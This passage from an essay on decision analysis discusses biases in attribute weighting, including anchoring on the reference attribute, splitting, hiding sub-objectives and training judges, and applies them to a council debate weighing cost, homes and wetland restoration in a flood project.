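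Debaters could also ignore the procedure and describe marsh and wet meadow in every speech. The rule governs only the list, so a judge who has heard about two habitats for an hour may still give more weight to the line they share.

### Questions that name the amounts

Swing and tradeoff questions state the range, and people adjust their weights to it much better than when they rate importance. Swing weights also seem steadier. In a study by Lienert and colleagues, they changed less over time than weights from a variant that combined swing weighting with SMART, although people found pure swing weighting slightly harder.

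Neither swing weighting nor tradeoff questions reliably protect against splitting. A judge who uses swing weighting can still give four lines 100, 90, 80 and 70 points. Tradeoffs may do better, since each question involves only two attributes and the judge doesn't see how long the list is, but they have their own bias.

It comes from the reference attribute, which the judge adjusts or matches in every comparison. The reference is usually the most important attribute. In the flood case, a judge who should lower the cost from 50 to 20 million euros to match 200 hectares might stop at 23 million. That saving scores 0.675 instead of 0.75, so nature gets too little weight relative to cost.

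If the analyst uses the least important attribute as the reference, the error reverses. The judge improves another attribute from its worst level until the gain matches the full range of the least important one. A judge who stops too early accepts too small a gain as a match, which makes the other attribute look more valuable than it is.

Sun and colleagues tested this with apartments that differed in rent (600 to 1,500 euros a month), commute (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Each of the 336 participants answered three tradeoff questions. The researchers used the answers to calculate weights with each reference alone, and then with both in a method called the best-worst tradeoff. The table gives the average weights, with the attributes in each participant's order of importance.

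| Reference attribute | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

Changing the reference moved the middle attribute's weight by 0.059, twice nature's margin in the flood case. Sun and colleagues also simulated choices among five apartments. The two single-reference rankings agreed at 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, so they ordered about 15% of pairs differently.

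Sun and colleagues conclude that using both references reduces the anchoring, because the combined weights mostly fall between the others. But they calculated the combined weights from the same answers, so an intermediate result was likely regardless of what caused the gap. With three attributes, the least important one must also have the same weight in the last two rows. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, and a weight between two biased ones need not be close to the true one. The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of reference affects the weights, but weaker evidence that using both references reduces the anchoring.

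The sample may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers excluded 68 people who gave answers outside the ranges or repeated the same value throughout, and two thirds of those who remained had a bachelor's or master's degree.

The extra question may be most useful as a consistency check. One participant's answers made the full range of rent worth 2.4 times the full range of the commute, and the commute worth twice the distance to the shops. Rent should then be worth 4.8 times the distance to the shops, but the participant's direct comparison gave 4. An analyst could ask about that discrepancy on the spot. Including these checks raises the number of questions for n attributes from n − 1 to 2n − 3, or from 9 to 17 for ten attributes.

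A debater who could influence the method would favor a particular reference attribute. If nature ranked in the middle, the wetland's advocate would want the least important attribute as the reference. The council should choose the reference in advance, along with the ranges.

### Keeping the parts out of sight

Marttunen and colleagues cite three studies whose analysts had participants weight the main objectives before showing them the sub-objectives. The analysts did this to keep the more detailed branches from getting too much weight. Marttunen and colleagues don't report whether it worked.

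In a debate, the judge would first see only cost, homes and nature, with their ranges, and would weight them. The judge would then see marsh and wet meadow and divide nature's weight between them. Because the judge would weight nature before seeing its parts, those parts couldn't make it more salient. But the weighting would have to come before the speeches, so the council would need to let judges revise their weights later if they can say what they learned.

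Hiding the parts conflicts with the advice to begin at the bottom of the tree, and a judge who sees only the word "nature" may forget about fish. The council can make this less likely by describing the whole range on one line, such as "from no restored habitat to 200 hectares, enough for birds and fish to breed". Hiding the parts also doesn't correct the asymmetry bias, in which each part of a large branch gets too little weight. And a debater who can't use the parts may try to change the headings, so the council has to keep those fixed too.

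### Training the judge

In Hämäläinen and Alaja's lake study, most students avoided the splitting bias after instruction and training. Nearly all of the local residents still showed it, and an objective's total weight grew in proportion to the number of its parts. Taken literally, this means splitting nature in two doubles its weight relative to cost. At L = 0.4, the same split raises that ratio by only a third.

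The residents are probably a better guide than the students to how a council would behave, since they had a stake in the outcome and no particular reason to be good at weighting exercises. Some of the students treated the task as a calculation, so their success may show that they could make the totals agree but reveal little about how they valued the lake.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is hope in attribute weighting*, are more optimistic. They tested whether learning the method would help, in experiments modelled on the original studies of splitting and ranges. They report that people who understand the method and know about the biases can be less affected by them. Pöyhönen calls these results very preliminary because the groups were small.

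Research on anchoring in other fields gives some reason to side with the lake study. In a review of that research, Sun and colleagues say that teaching people about the bias or encouraging them to reflect has often had limited effect, while restructuring the task has worked more consistently. A council would therefore do better to rely on a fixed list and well-designed questions than on a warning to the judge.

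Pöyhönen is more hopeful about having an analyst question decision-makers as they assign weights, though it was not yet known whether this is enough to prevent the biases. The laboratory results apply most directly to surveys, where people fill in weights on paper and nobody questions their answers. A judge who fills in a form after the speeches is in much the same position.

An AI judge might behave more like the students. It could learn from one sentence of instruction that the parts must add up to the whole, and then pass the sum check by doing the addition. To find out whether the instruction changed anything else, the analyst would have to give the short and long lists to separate copies of the judge and compare their verdicts.
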